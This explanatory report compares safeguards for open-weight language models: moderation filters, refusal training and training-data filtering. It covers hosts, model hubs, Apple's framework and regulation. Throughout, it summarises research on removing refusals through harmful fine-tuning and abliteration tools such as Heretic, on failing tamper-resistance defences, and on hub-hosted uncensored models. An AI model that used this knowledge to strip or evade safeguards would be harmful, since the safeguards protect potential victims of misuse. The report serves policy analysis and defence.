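The operator also holds the user accounts. The homework firm can suspend a pupil who keeps trying to get past its filter, but the developer can't. When a person runs the model alone, there is no account to suspend.

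Updates also depend on the operator. A business with a single service can update its filter for all its users in minutes. The many old versions of Ollama still in use suggest that other operators would take months to update or never do so, so attackers could keep using weaknesses that the developer had already fixed.

### Businesses that want a filter

The argument that the operator controls the filter is strongest when someone runs a model alone and wants harmful answers. It is much weaker when a business runs the model for customers, because they can't switch off the filter. The protection then resembles that of any other hosted service, even though the model is open-weight. The business also has its own reasons to want a filter, such as protecting its reputation and complying with the law.

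A separate filter can enforce rules for these operators that refusal training can't. The homework firm may want to stop its model from writing a pupil's whole essay, a request that is acceptable elsewhere. No developer would train that refusal into a general-purpose model, but with a guard that accepts written rules, the firm can add the rule itself and change it next term.

Newer guards are getting better at adapting to an operator's policy. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter guard that takes the policy at the time of use. On a test with changing policies, it scored 88.2, higher than every other dedicated guard in the comparison and slightly below Gemma 4 26B, a far larger general-purpose model that scored 88.8. AdaGuard takes longer when it reasons about a case before deciding, because it generates more text, and this delay could be a problem for a chatbot.

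Operators can't assume that a guard will let them define their own risk categories. According to a comparison in *TRACE* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron guard does, but WildGuard doesn't.

Businesses can also add a filter without running a guard themselves. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, sells a gateway that can send prompts and replies to Microsoft's content-safety service. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a setting that determines whether the gateway returns an error or lets requests through unchecked when that service fails. Even a business that wants a filter may choose to let requests through, because its customers will notice an outage sooner than a missing filter.

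Nobody seems to have published how many operators of open-weight models use a filter. Products like MuleSoft's show that companies expect businesses to want one, and the Ollama surveys suggest that guards are uncommon on servers left open to the internet. Neither is much evidence about a bank's private servers or laptops that no scan can reach. When Reuters asked Meta about developers' responsibility for misuse of open models, the company wouldn't discuss it but pointed to its protection tools, though their availability doesn't show how many people use them.

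Even a good count of the operators who run a filter would be hard to interpret, because harmful requests aren't spread evenly among operators. Suppose that 90% of operators run a filter with 95% recall, but 60% of harmful requests go to the 10% who don't. The filter would check only 40% of harmful requests and stop 38% of the total. Researchers would need to know how many harmful requests go to models without a filter, but often nobody monitors those models.

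## How durable is refusal training once the weights are public?

Refusal training works without the operator's cooperation, because the refusals are part of the weights. Someone who installs a model to summarise emails gets the refusals automatically, and so does a stranger who finds an Ollama server open to the internet. But anyone who has the weights can remove most of the refusals at modest cost, or weaken them by accident.

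### What an unaltered copy refuses

Refusals held back much of what OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b could do, but they did not remove the ability. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave the model long written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After the researchers removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the experts.

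A model's default refusals are only as good as the developer's training. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and scored their replies to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (specific and convincing help). Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone had altered it, so people who download it get little protection. In OpenAI's tests, even gpt-oss never refused hacking exercises like those security students use for practice.

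The default also belongs to a particular copy. If someone publishes a version without refusals, everyone who downloads that version starts without them.

### Losing refusals by accident

Businesses often fine-tune a downloaded model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. The firm with the homework helper might use a few thousand maths problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, made two models substantially less safe, although fine-tuning on harmful examples reduced safety more.

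In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after deliberate attempts to remove its refusals. The 0.35 is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because they tried many training settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model, provided it lowered the model's score on a general test by no more than a tenth. A firm building a maths tutor would choose the settings that produced the best tutor. But if it checked only the tutor's maths, it wouldn't notice that the model had become more willing to help with harmful requests.

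*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. On this account, refusals are easy to lose but can be recovered. *RefusalGuard* proposes a way of fine-tuning that preserves more of them. Both papers are mainly useful to a firm that knows about the problem and wants to fix it.

A separate guard model has an advantage here, because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the guard.

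### Training a model to resist changes

Researchers have tried to make the weights resist tampering, so that removing the refusals takes more effort. The developer has to finish this work before release, while an attacker can study the released weights and decide how long to train.

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 of these defences and found two main strategies. One tries to make harmful training ineffective, for example by simulating an attack during development and adjusting the weights so that the refusals survive it. The other tries to make the model lose its general abilities as it learns to give harmful answers, which would leave the attacker with a useless model.

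The researchers applied six of the defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each defended model on harmful examples at three intensities. This training made the model more harmful in all 72 runs. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale that Hossain and colleagues used, though the smallest rise was only 0.022. On Llama 3.1 at the highest intensity, the defences made almost no difference. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

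The best result came from the VAA defence on the Zephyr model, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But even before the attack, the defended Zephyr scored only 0.425 on tests of general ability, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version. Few people would choose to use a model that had lost so much general ability. Zloczower and colleagues also ran each combination only once and can't say whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

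Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off. A defence called TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the model's accuracy on a difficult general test fell from about 45% to 18%, partly because it stopped giving answers in the right format. For each of the 21 models, including five with published defences, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74 while preserving most of the model's abilities.

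These defences may do more to prevent the accidental loss of refusals. One of them, CRL, reduced the score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, though it barely affected deliberate attacks. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, with little training and only 2% harmful examples. Booster, a defence they had tuned against this attack, cut the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore help a firm whose training data happened to contain a few bad examples, but they would not stop someone who set out to remove the refusals.

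Claims about new defences need independent testing. Casper and colleagues note that the inventors of a defence often report that it resists training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred training steps. A step is one small adjustment to the weights and can draw on several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

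### Removing what the model has learned

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge after the main training, for instance by scrambling the model's internal response to text on dangerous subjects.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared unlearning with filtering a subject out of the training data. It used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tested models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Before any further training, the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it improved almost immediately when trained on medical articles. At the largest size, the most heavily filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up with an ordinary model. Unlearning seems to have hidden much of the knowledge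 without removing it.

### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering a model's training text is the more durable approach. It also uses a classifier, but the classifier runs before the model is trained, so people who download the weights have no filter to switch off.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their system worked much like a platform's moderation. A program searched every document for listed words, and any document with at least two could go to a classifier for a closer look. About 8.4% of the documents in the main training set had at least two. The strictest version of the filter removed them all without this second check, including many harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed to train the model.

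The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless biology. They had to discard many of the questions because a model could often guess the answer without knowing any biology. For example, choosing the longest option was right 46% of the time.

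The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test whose answers were hardest to guess, and about as well as the unfiltered model on general subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what the best methods applied after the main training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text.

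The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, but none of the defences held when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters more now that many models can search the web, although a person who can find the right document may not need much help from the model.

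The experiment is also a limited guide to current models. The models it tested were much less capable than others of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. They answered only multiple-choice questions, which test knowledge of facts about viruses rather than the ability to make a weapon.

### Whether the filtering lasts

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, because anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data.

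Finding the data may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues used documents from an existing research project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how much of an obstacle this would be in practice.

Removing data from a model's training set is only a small obstacle if the data are public. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences rather than text. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

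It is unclear whether filtering will last longer in bigger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more of the filtered-out data to recover, even as a share of their original training, but Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their language models grew. All of these models are far smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines the *Deep Ignorance* models and shows that rearranging a model's weights, without changing its answers or training data, can change which of two models relearns the filtered material more slowly. Slow relearning may therefore depend partly on how an attack interacts with the weights, so it doesn't prove that the missing knowledge is the only barrier. The result applies to particular attacks and doesn't show that filtering training data is useless.

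*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tries to improve on filtering by alternating ordinary training on filtered data with steps that make the model worse at medical text. Its 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up as a model trained with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to *Deep Ignorance*, a cost of $100 would become about $2,000, which a determined group could still afford.

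*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the developer confines knowledge of a subject to certain parameters during training and then removes those parameters. In a test with biology articles from Wikipedia, this removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. It also worked better when articles were mislabelled, which is useful because no classifier will find every dangerous document.

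### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

When deciding whether to release gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed people would remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues tried to find out what a capable attacker could then do with the larger gpt-oss model. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

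OpenAI's researchers first reduced the model's refusal rate to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity.

The altered model beat o3, then one of OpenAI's hosted models, by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. The extra training made little difference to its hacking ability. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

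OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded the altered gpt-oss didn't reach that level either. The company also found that other open-weight models already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. It hadn't given those models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them.

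OpenAI had also reduced some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training by about half. gpt-oss still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction, so the reduction had no clear effect. *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its filter flagged, which may explain the difference in results, since a model can often learn a fact from half of the documents that mention it.

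These tests supported the release because gpt-oss stayed below the High level even without its refusals. They don't suggest that the refusals would last. The same reasoning wouldn't justify releasing a model that reached the High level. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open-weight models might eventually get there, and that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the last.

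Few developers have published comparable evidence. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

### Why filtering works better for knowledge than for behaviour

Data filtering can't do everything that refusal training does. Detailed knowledge of how to modify a virus comes from a fairly small set of documents, and a model that never sees them may not learn it. But a tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests doesn't require any particular facts, and a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one.

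O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this distinction may explain puzzling earlier results. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested one such set of models and found that the filtered versions weren't consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes either. A model may need training on some toxic text to recognise it and decline to produce more.

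In medicine, however, Rathi and Radford found that filtering could make refusal training easier. They removed individual medical words and phrases from the training text, then taught the model to refuse medical questions. It refused new medical questions about twice as often as a model trained on unfiltered text, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

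The researchers think the first model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. That wouldn't work for insults, which mostly use words the model has seen in harmless contexts. Relying on unfamiliarity also makes fine distinctions within a subject difficult. The filtered models could recognise medical text but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

Some technical subjects are also hard to filter. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has been less successful for narrow scientific topics, and that it's unclear whether filtering could remove knowledge of cyberattacks while leaving the knowledge defenders need. Filtering might therefore support refusals on biological weapons, but a developer would still need another safeguard against harassment and fraud.

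### The three safeguards compared

An asterisk marks an entry that rests on thin evidence.

| | Separate filter | Refusal training | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default coverage | Only copies whose operator runs it* | Every unaltered copy, for whatever the developer trained it to refuse | Every unaltered copy, but only for the subjects removed |
| Effort to remove | Almost none for whoever controls the software | Modest, and harmless fine-tuning can weaken it | Greater, but still under $100 of computing in small models if the data are available* |
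| Updates after release | The developer can publish a new version, but operators have to install it | Requires new weights, and old copies stay as they are | Requires new weights and usually a new training run |
| Cost to harmless users | Wrongly blocked requests and extra computing | Wrongly refused requests* | Missing knowledge of the subject and perhaps of related ones* |

Nobody seems to have counted how many operators run a moderation filter, so its coverage is uncertain. Estimates of the effort needed to undo data filtering come from tests on small models with stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The effort may be quite different for a large model and knowledge of a real weapon.

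Refusal training and filters are especially hard to compare on how much they hinder harmless users. Hossain et al. and Zloczower et al. measured replies to harmful requests and scores on general tests, neither of which shows how often a model refuses harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. A fair comparison would put the same harmless requests to a model with refusal training and to one with a filter instead.

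O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability from data filtering, but their tests would probably not reveal a gap that mattered only to specialists. Rathi and Radford found a slight loss in biology when they removed medical data. A toxicology student whose question sets off a moderation classifier can ask the operator to adjust it. If the developer left the subject out of the training data, the student has to supply the missing material or find another model.

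## Who else could run the filter, and how much use would it cover?

Someone who runs a model alone can leave the filter off, but a lot of open-weight use depends on another company that could run its own check. The table lists the main candidates.

| Party | What it can see | What it can enforce | What it does now | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service that runs the model | Requests, replies and accounts | Blocked replies, closed accounts | Some filter by default, others leave it to customers | People who change host, rent a bare machine or download the weights |
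| Model hub | Uploaded models and download counts | Removal of models, suspension of uploaders | Removes some models that break its rules | People who already have a copy or find one elsewhere |
| Maker of the operating system | Requests that apps send through its own framework | A filter on its built-in model | Apple filters its own model | People whose apps use a different model |
| Service that carries the output | What people post or send | Removal of posts, closed accounts | Ordinary content moderation | People who use the answer privately |

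### Cloud services

A cloud service can run an open-weight model itself and charge for each request. Every prompt and reply then passes through the service's software. It can instead rent the customer a machine to install the weights on. In that case the service knows who is paying and how busy the machine is, but it normally doesn't look at what the customer's software is doing, and many customers, such as banks and hospitals, would leave if it did.

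A service that runs the model has most of a platform's powers. It also handles requests from many customers, so it would probably notice a new jailbreak sooner than a small firm would.

Companies differ in how they use these powers. In 2025 Microsoft's Azure filtered prompts and replies by default for open-weight models that it ran and billed by the request, but not for those that customers put on dedicated machines. Amazon's Bedrock left customers to set up the content filter, and separately ran automated checks for abuse. Together AI, which specialises in hosting open-weight models, let customers add a moderation classifier such as Llama Guard. Mistral, a French developer that publishes some of its weights and also runs a hosted service, has terms that allow it to monitor use by automated means, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, though this right does not oblige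 it to block anything.

A start-up that used Azure in this way got a filter by default, while one that used Bedrock got one only if somebody set it up. Two apps built on the same weights could therefore have quite different safeguards, and their users would have no way to tell.

Nobody seems to have published a test that sends the same harmful requests to one open-weight model on several hosts. The test would be cheap, and since the weights would be the same, any differences in the answers would come mostly from the hosts' filters and settings. DeepSeek's test of R1 with its filter on and off suggests the differences could be large.

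The main weakness of filtering by cloud services is that customers can change host. Anthropic decides which cloud services may offer Claude, but any company with the hardware can offer DeepSeek's open-weight models. Switching between hosts may take a few lines of code, and some hosts will compete for customers whom others block, as Abliteration already does. A strict filter at one host therefore mostly covers people with no particular reason to leave. Filtering at every large host would cover many more people.

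### Model hubs

Hugging Face, the largest model hub, has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the announcement of the deal by NVIDIA's chief executive (Huang, 2026). A hub can moderate the models it hosts, since it can read their descriptions, test them and count their downloads, but it can't see or moderate what people do with them on their own machines.

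Hugging Face's content policy bans material "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes it. The policy also bans attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. Hugging Face can remove a model or suspend the account that uploaded it.

A rule about what a model is designed for is hard to apply to a model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. Such a model will write malicious code if asked, but it will also write a violent scene for a novelist. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published by the AI news site Transformer in November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards.

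That is only about 0.2% of the models on the site, but the percentage is a poor measure of the risk, because one popular altered model can serve everyone who wants one. The count also leaves out altered models without these tags, and it doesn't show how many people downloaded the tagged ones or why.

In early October Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. The same uploader's other altered models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that refused 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Models that other uploaders advertise for offensive cyber work also stayed up. One of those uploaders claims to have tested its model by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't tell Transformer why it had removed one model and left the others.

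The last group seems to break the policy on any reading, since the uploaders say what the models are for. It is harder to decide whether a hub should also remove altered models that nobody markets for crime. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that handing out finished copies on a mass scale is different. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, replied that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the technique possible, said he felt torn.

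Moderation by model hubs would help refusal training more than it would help filters. Removing refusals takes modest effort, but downloading a copy without them takes no more effort than downloading the original. If hubs stopped distributing such copies, people would have to remove the refusals themselves, and some wouldn't bother. Filters would gain much less, because even an unaltered download usually works without one. The gain for refusal training might still be small, since tools such as Heretic have made refusals much easier to remove.

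Hugging Face could find the 6,500 models without a classifier because their uploaders have labelled them. After a ban, uploaders would probably drop the labels, and Hugging Face would have to test models by sending them harmful requests and comparing their answers with the original model's. It would also need a rule for models that refuse little even when unaltered, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Models banned from one hub can also reappear on another. When Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors, its users saved copies and uploaded them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort to archive them. Civitai had given uploaders a short period before removal, which also gave the archivists time. Hubs could share fingerprints of banned model files, as platforms do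 with videos, but any further training changes the file, so an ordinary fingerprint would no longer match.

When Transformer asked about these models in 2025, Hugging Face said its team was always working to identify content that broke its rules, and it invited people to report more. The company didn't answer when asked whether it was looking for such models itself or relying on others to find them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

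Tools for removing refusals, such as Heretic, can spread separately from models. Heretic is on GitHub, a site for sharing software. GitHub's policy *Synthetic media and AI tools* bans projects designed to make child sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub also considers how a project is configured and marketed. The policy doesn't clearly ban a general tool for removing refusals.

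### Operating systems

Apple includes a language model with about 3 billion parameters in the software of its phones, tablets and computers. The model runs on the device, and other companies' apps can use it through a framework that also applies a filter. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) explains that the filter checks both the model's input and its output. The output check is there partly for prompts written to get past the input check.

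An app can't remove the filter because it never receives the model's weights. It sends a request to the framework, which runs the model and the guardrails and returns either a reply or an error. The framework is part of the operating system, and an iPhone won't normally run an altered version of that system. To use this model without the filter, the owner would have to break the phone's protections, which is much harder than deleting a few lines of code from a downloaded program.

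Apple can also update its model through ordinary system updates, a power that the developer of an open-weight model loses. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions so far. People delay updates, but far more will install a new version of iOS than will look for a new guard model.

The arrangement doesn't test whether a filter can replace refusal training, because Apple uses both. In a post on Apple's developer forum, *Foundation Models*, the maker of an app that summarises people's glucose and menstrual cycle data reports that every request failed after an update to a test version of iOS 27. The filter let the requests through on a looser setting, but the model itself refused them.

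Other developers complain about the filter. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the maker of a snooker app reports that it blocked the request "Tell me about Judd Trump", presumably because the player shares a surname with a president. The developer says the looser setting fixed the problem for ordinary text. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, another developer reports that the filter rejected any news article about someone dying. A handful of complaints can't establish a false-positive rate, and Apple doesn't seem to have published one. But the complaints do show that when one company sets the filter for everybody, an app developer can ask Apple to fix it, choose the looser setting where that works, or use a different model.

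Using a different model became much easier in 2026. Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) explains that the same framework now works with nearly any language model, including thousands of open-weight models from Hugging Face. To switch from Apple's model, a developer changes the one line of code that names it. Apple's documentation describes the guardrails as a setting of Apple's own model, and the presentation doesn't mention guardrails for other models.

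Apple could probably extend the filter to any model that an app runs through the framework. Under the new design, the framework passes the conversation to the model and receives the reply piece by piece, so it could check the text at both points. But an app can also run a model with its own code and avoid the framework. Apple could forbid this on iPhones through its App Store rules. On a Mac or Windows computer, people can install programs such as Ollama from the internet, and the operating system's maker would have to block ordinary software to prevent this.

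Even then, an operating system could enforce a filter only on programs it can recognise as language models, and running a model looks much like any other heavy calculation. A stricter system would have to inspect what people do on their own machines, which would raise many of the same objections as Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos.

### Services that carry the output

A social network can remove a fake image without knowing which model produced it, and its rules still apply if the user removed the model's filter or never had one. For harms that need an audience or a victim, such as fraud, harassment and propaganda, platform moderation catches some of what the model's own safeguards miss.

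Regulators can also put pressure on websites that sell a model's output. In September 2025, eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned a UK-based company about three "nudify" services that were receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia and had offered options such as "schoolgirl" images. The company then withdrew the services from Australia. Payment processors have influence too, as the Civitai case shows, because a site that can't take money may have to close or change its rules.

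None of this helps when the output stays private, as instructions for a weapon usually would. Even when the output reaches a platform, the platform's classifier checks it only after the model has produced it, and may miss it.

### What the law requires

Australia has rules specifically for model hubs. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) defines a "model distribution platform" as a service that makes machine-learning models available and lets users upload them. Such a service must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use a model to make child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism. If the service learns that an uploader has broken this requirement, it must act, and in court it must produce evidence of what it did.

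Hugging Face added this duty to its terms after eSafety raised concerns. The regulator announced the change in November 2025 (eSafety, 2025) and can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if the company doesn't enforce its terms. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* shows the duty still in place in August 2026.

Read literally, the duty could apply to many text models without refusals. Prohibited material under the standard includes written descriptions of child abuse and instructions for terrorist acts. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result has arguably increased the risk that the model will produce such material. But the standard requires only "appropriate" steps, which depend partly on the level of risk, and eSafety's public complaints have concerned tools that make images. A court or the regulator would have to decide how far the duty extends.

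The standard doesn't treat material that people generate elsewhere with a downloaded model as part of the hub's service, with an exception for complaints. Its sections on detecting known abuse and terrorist material apply to services where people store files, but not to hubs.

Companies have also argued about who counts as a hub. In a response included in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), GitHub told the regulator that its site was not built to distribute models and that it blocks ordinary uploads larger than 100 mebibytes. That limit is far below the size of most models, but a tool for removing refusals can be small.

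Services that run models have different duties under the same standard. A public service that can generate extreme sexual or violent material is classed as high-risk unless its controls make that risk immaterial. This gives the operator a legal reason to run an effective filter, although refusal training could also reduce the risk enough. Duties are light for services that supply models for businesses to build into their own products. A cloud host that sells to businesses may therefore have little to do, while the company that offers the finished chatbot to the public carries most of the responsibility.

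The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on developers. Since August 2025, they have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though those who release models openly are exempt from some of the documentation. Developers of the most capable models, including open ones, must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

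The Act doesn't say whether a developer should use a filter or refusal training. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives both as examples of safeguards. It also calls for safeguards to withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. A developer that published weights would have trouble showing that its safeguards could do this, whether it relied on a removable filter or only on refusals.

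Someone who removes a model's refusals usually doesn't take on these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act's timetable let the Commission start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly it will apply the rules.

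The EU's Digital Services Act covers hubs and social networks as hosts of what users upload. They have to deal with reports of illegal content, but member states can't require them to monitor everything they host. A model without refusals isn't illegal in itself, so a report about one doesn't have the same force as a report about an illegal image. The strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so it probably falls below this threshold, though the law also counts visitors without accounts.

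China regulates AI services offered to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require operators to stop illegal content when they find it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. Operators must also act against users who misuse the service. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they largely don't cover a person who runs a downloaded copy at home.

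A Chinese technical standard that took effect in November 2025 is more specific. It calls for a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which resembles the first stage of DeepSeek's filter. It also calls for tests in which the service refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of the sensitive questions it should answer. A replacement for refusal training would have to pass similar tests of recall and false positives. Because the tests measure how the service behaves, an operator could probably pass them with a filter, refusal training or both. They don't measure whether either safeguard survives when someone downloads the weights.

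Licences could in principle extend a developer's rules to everyone with a copy of the model. The licence for Meta's Llama 4 prohibits a list of uses and the removal of the model's safety measures. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks these terms, but only if it finds out, and losing a licence is a weak deterrent to someone already committing a crime. Licences probably work best on companies that have lawyers and a reputation to protect, most of which would have run a filter anyway.

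Many developers don't require people to run a filter. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Both licences let people alter the model and pass it on without running a filter.

### How much use a filter would cover

To estimate coverage, we would need to know how requests to open-weight models divide among cloud services, businesses' own servers, apps and people who run models on their own. Nobody seems to have measured this.

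The available numbers don't measure how much use a filter would cover. More than 200,000 companies use Hugging Face, according to Huang, but a company may find a model there and then run it on Azure. Downloads are also a poor guide to use, because one download can serve a million people, and an automated system can download the same model a thousand times without anyone using it.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, reported with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in late 2025 that open-weight models handled about a third of the text going through its service. Open-weight models therefore get substantial use through hosts, where somebody could run a filter. The figure doesn't show how many hosts did, and it leaves out models that people run themselves.

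An example with invented figures shows what the missing numbers would tell us.

| How people reach the model | Share of all requests | Share of harmful requests | Requests checked by a filter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Through a cloud service that runs it | 50% | 25% | 80% |
| Through a business with its own servers | 20% | 5% | 60% |
| Through an app that runs it on a device | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| By running it alone | 20% | 60% | 5% |

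In this example, filters check 58% of all requests but only 31% of harmful ones, because people with harmful aims more often run the model themselves. If the filters catch 95% of the harmful requests they check, they would stop about 29% of all harmful requests. A survey of ordinary users would badly overstate this protection.

If a new law made every cloud service run a filter and nobody changed their behaviour, coverage of harmful requests would rise from 31% to 36%. But the people who had been using unfiltered hosts would have a reason to leave. If all of them began running models themselves, coverage would stay at about 31%. The benefit depends on how many would instead give up or accept a weaker model.

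Even if every cloud service, business and app ran a filter, coverage in this example would reach only 43%. The largest unknown is therefore the share of harmful requests that come from people running models on their own, the use that outsiders can observe least.

That share probably differs between models. The smaller gpt-oss runs on a laptop, so anyone can easily avoid a filter. DeepSeek's R1 needs much more expensive hardware, so most people who want the full model will use it through a cloud service. Cloud hosts' filters may therefore work best for the largest and most capable open-weight models, where a safeguard is most valuable. But a well-funded group can rent the machines and run a large model without a filter, and small models keep improving.

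Likely coverage also depends on the harm. A teenager who wants a fake nude image of a classmate will probably use a website or an app, so a filter there could stop many cases. A criminal group that plans to send a million fraudulent emails has good reason to set up its own model, since the cost per email will be tiny. An average coverage rate is a poor guide to the risk from the rare person who wants to build a weapon, because that person needs to find only one unfiltered copy.

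Cloud services could provide better data on hosted use by publishing how many requests they handle for each open-weight model, how many a filter checks and how many it blocks, much as Facebook reports its removals. For models that people run on their own, researchers would have to work backwards from known cases of misuse. Casper and colleagues recommend more work on tracing outputs and altered models back to their source. If investigators could identify the model behind a fraud and how the offender had run it, a few hundred such cases would give a rough estimate of the missing share, though only for detected crimes.
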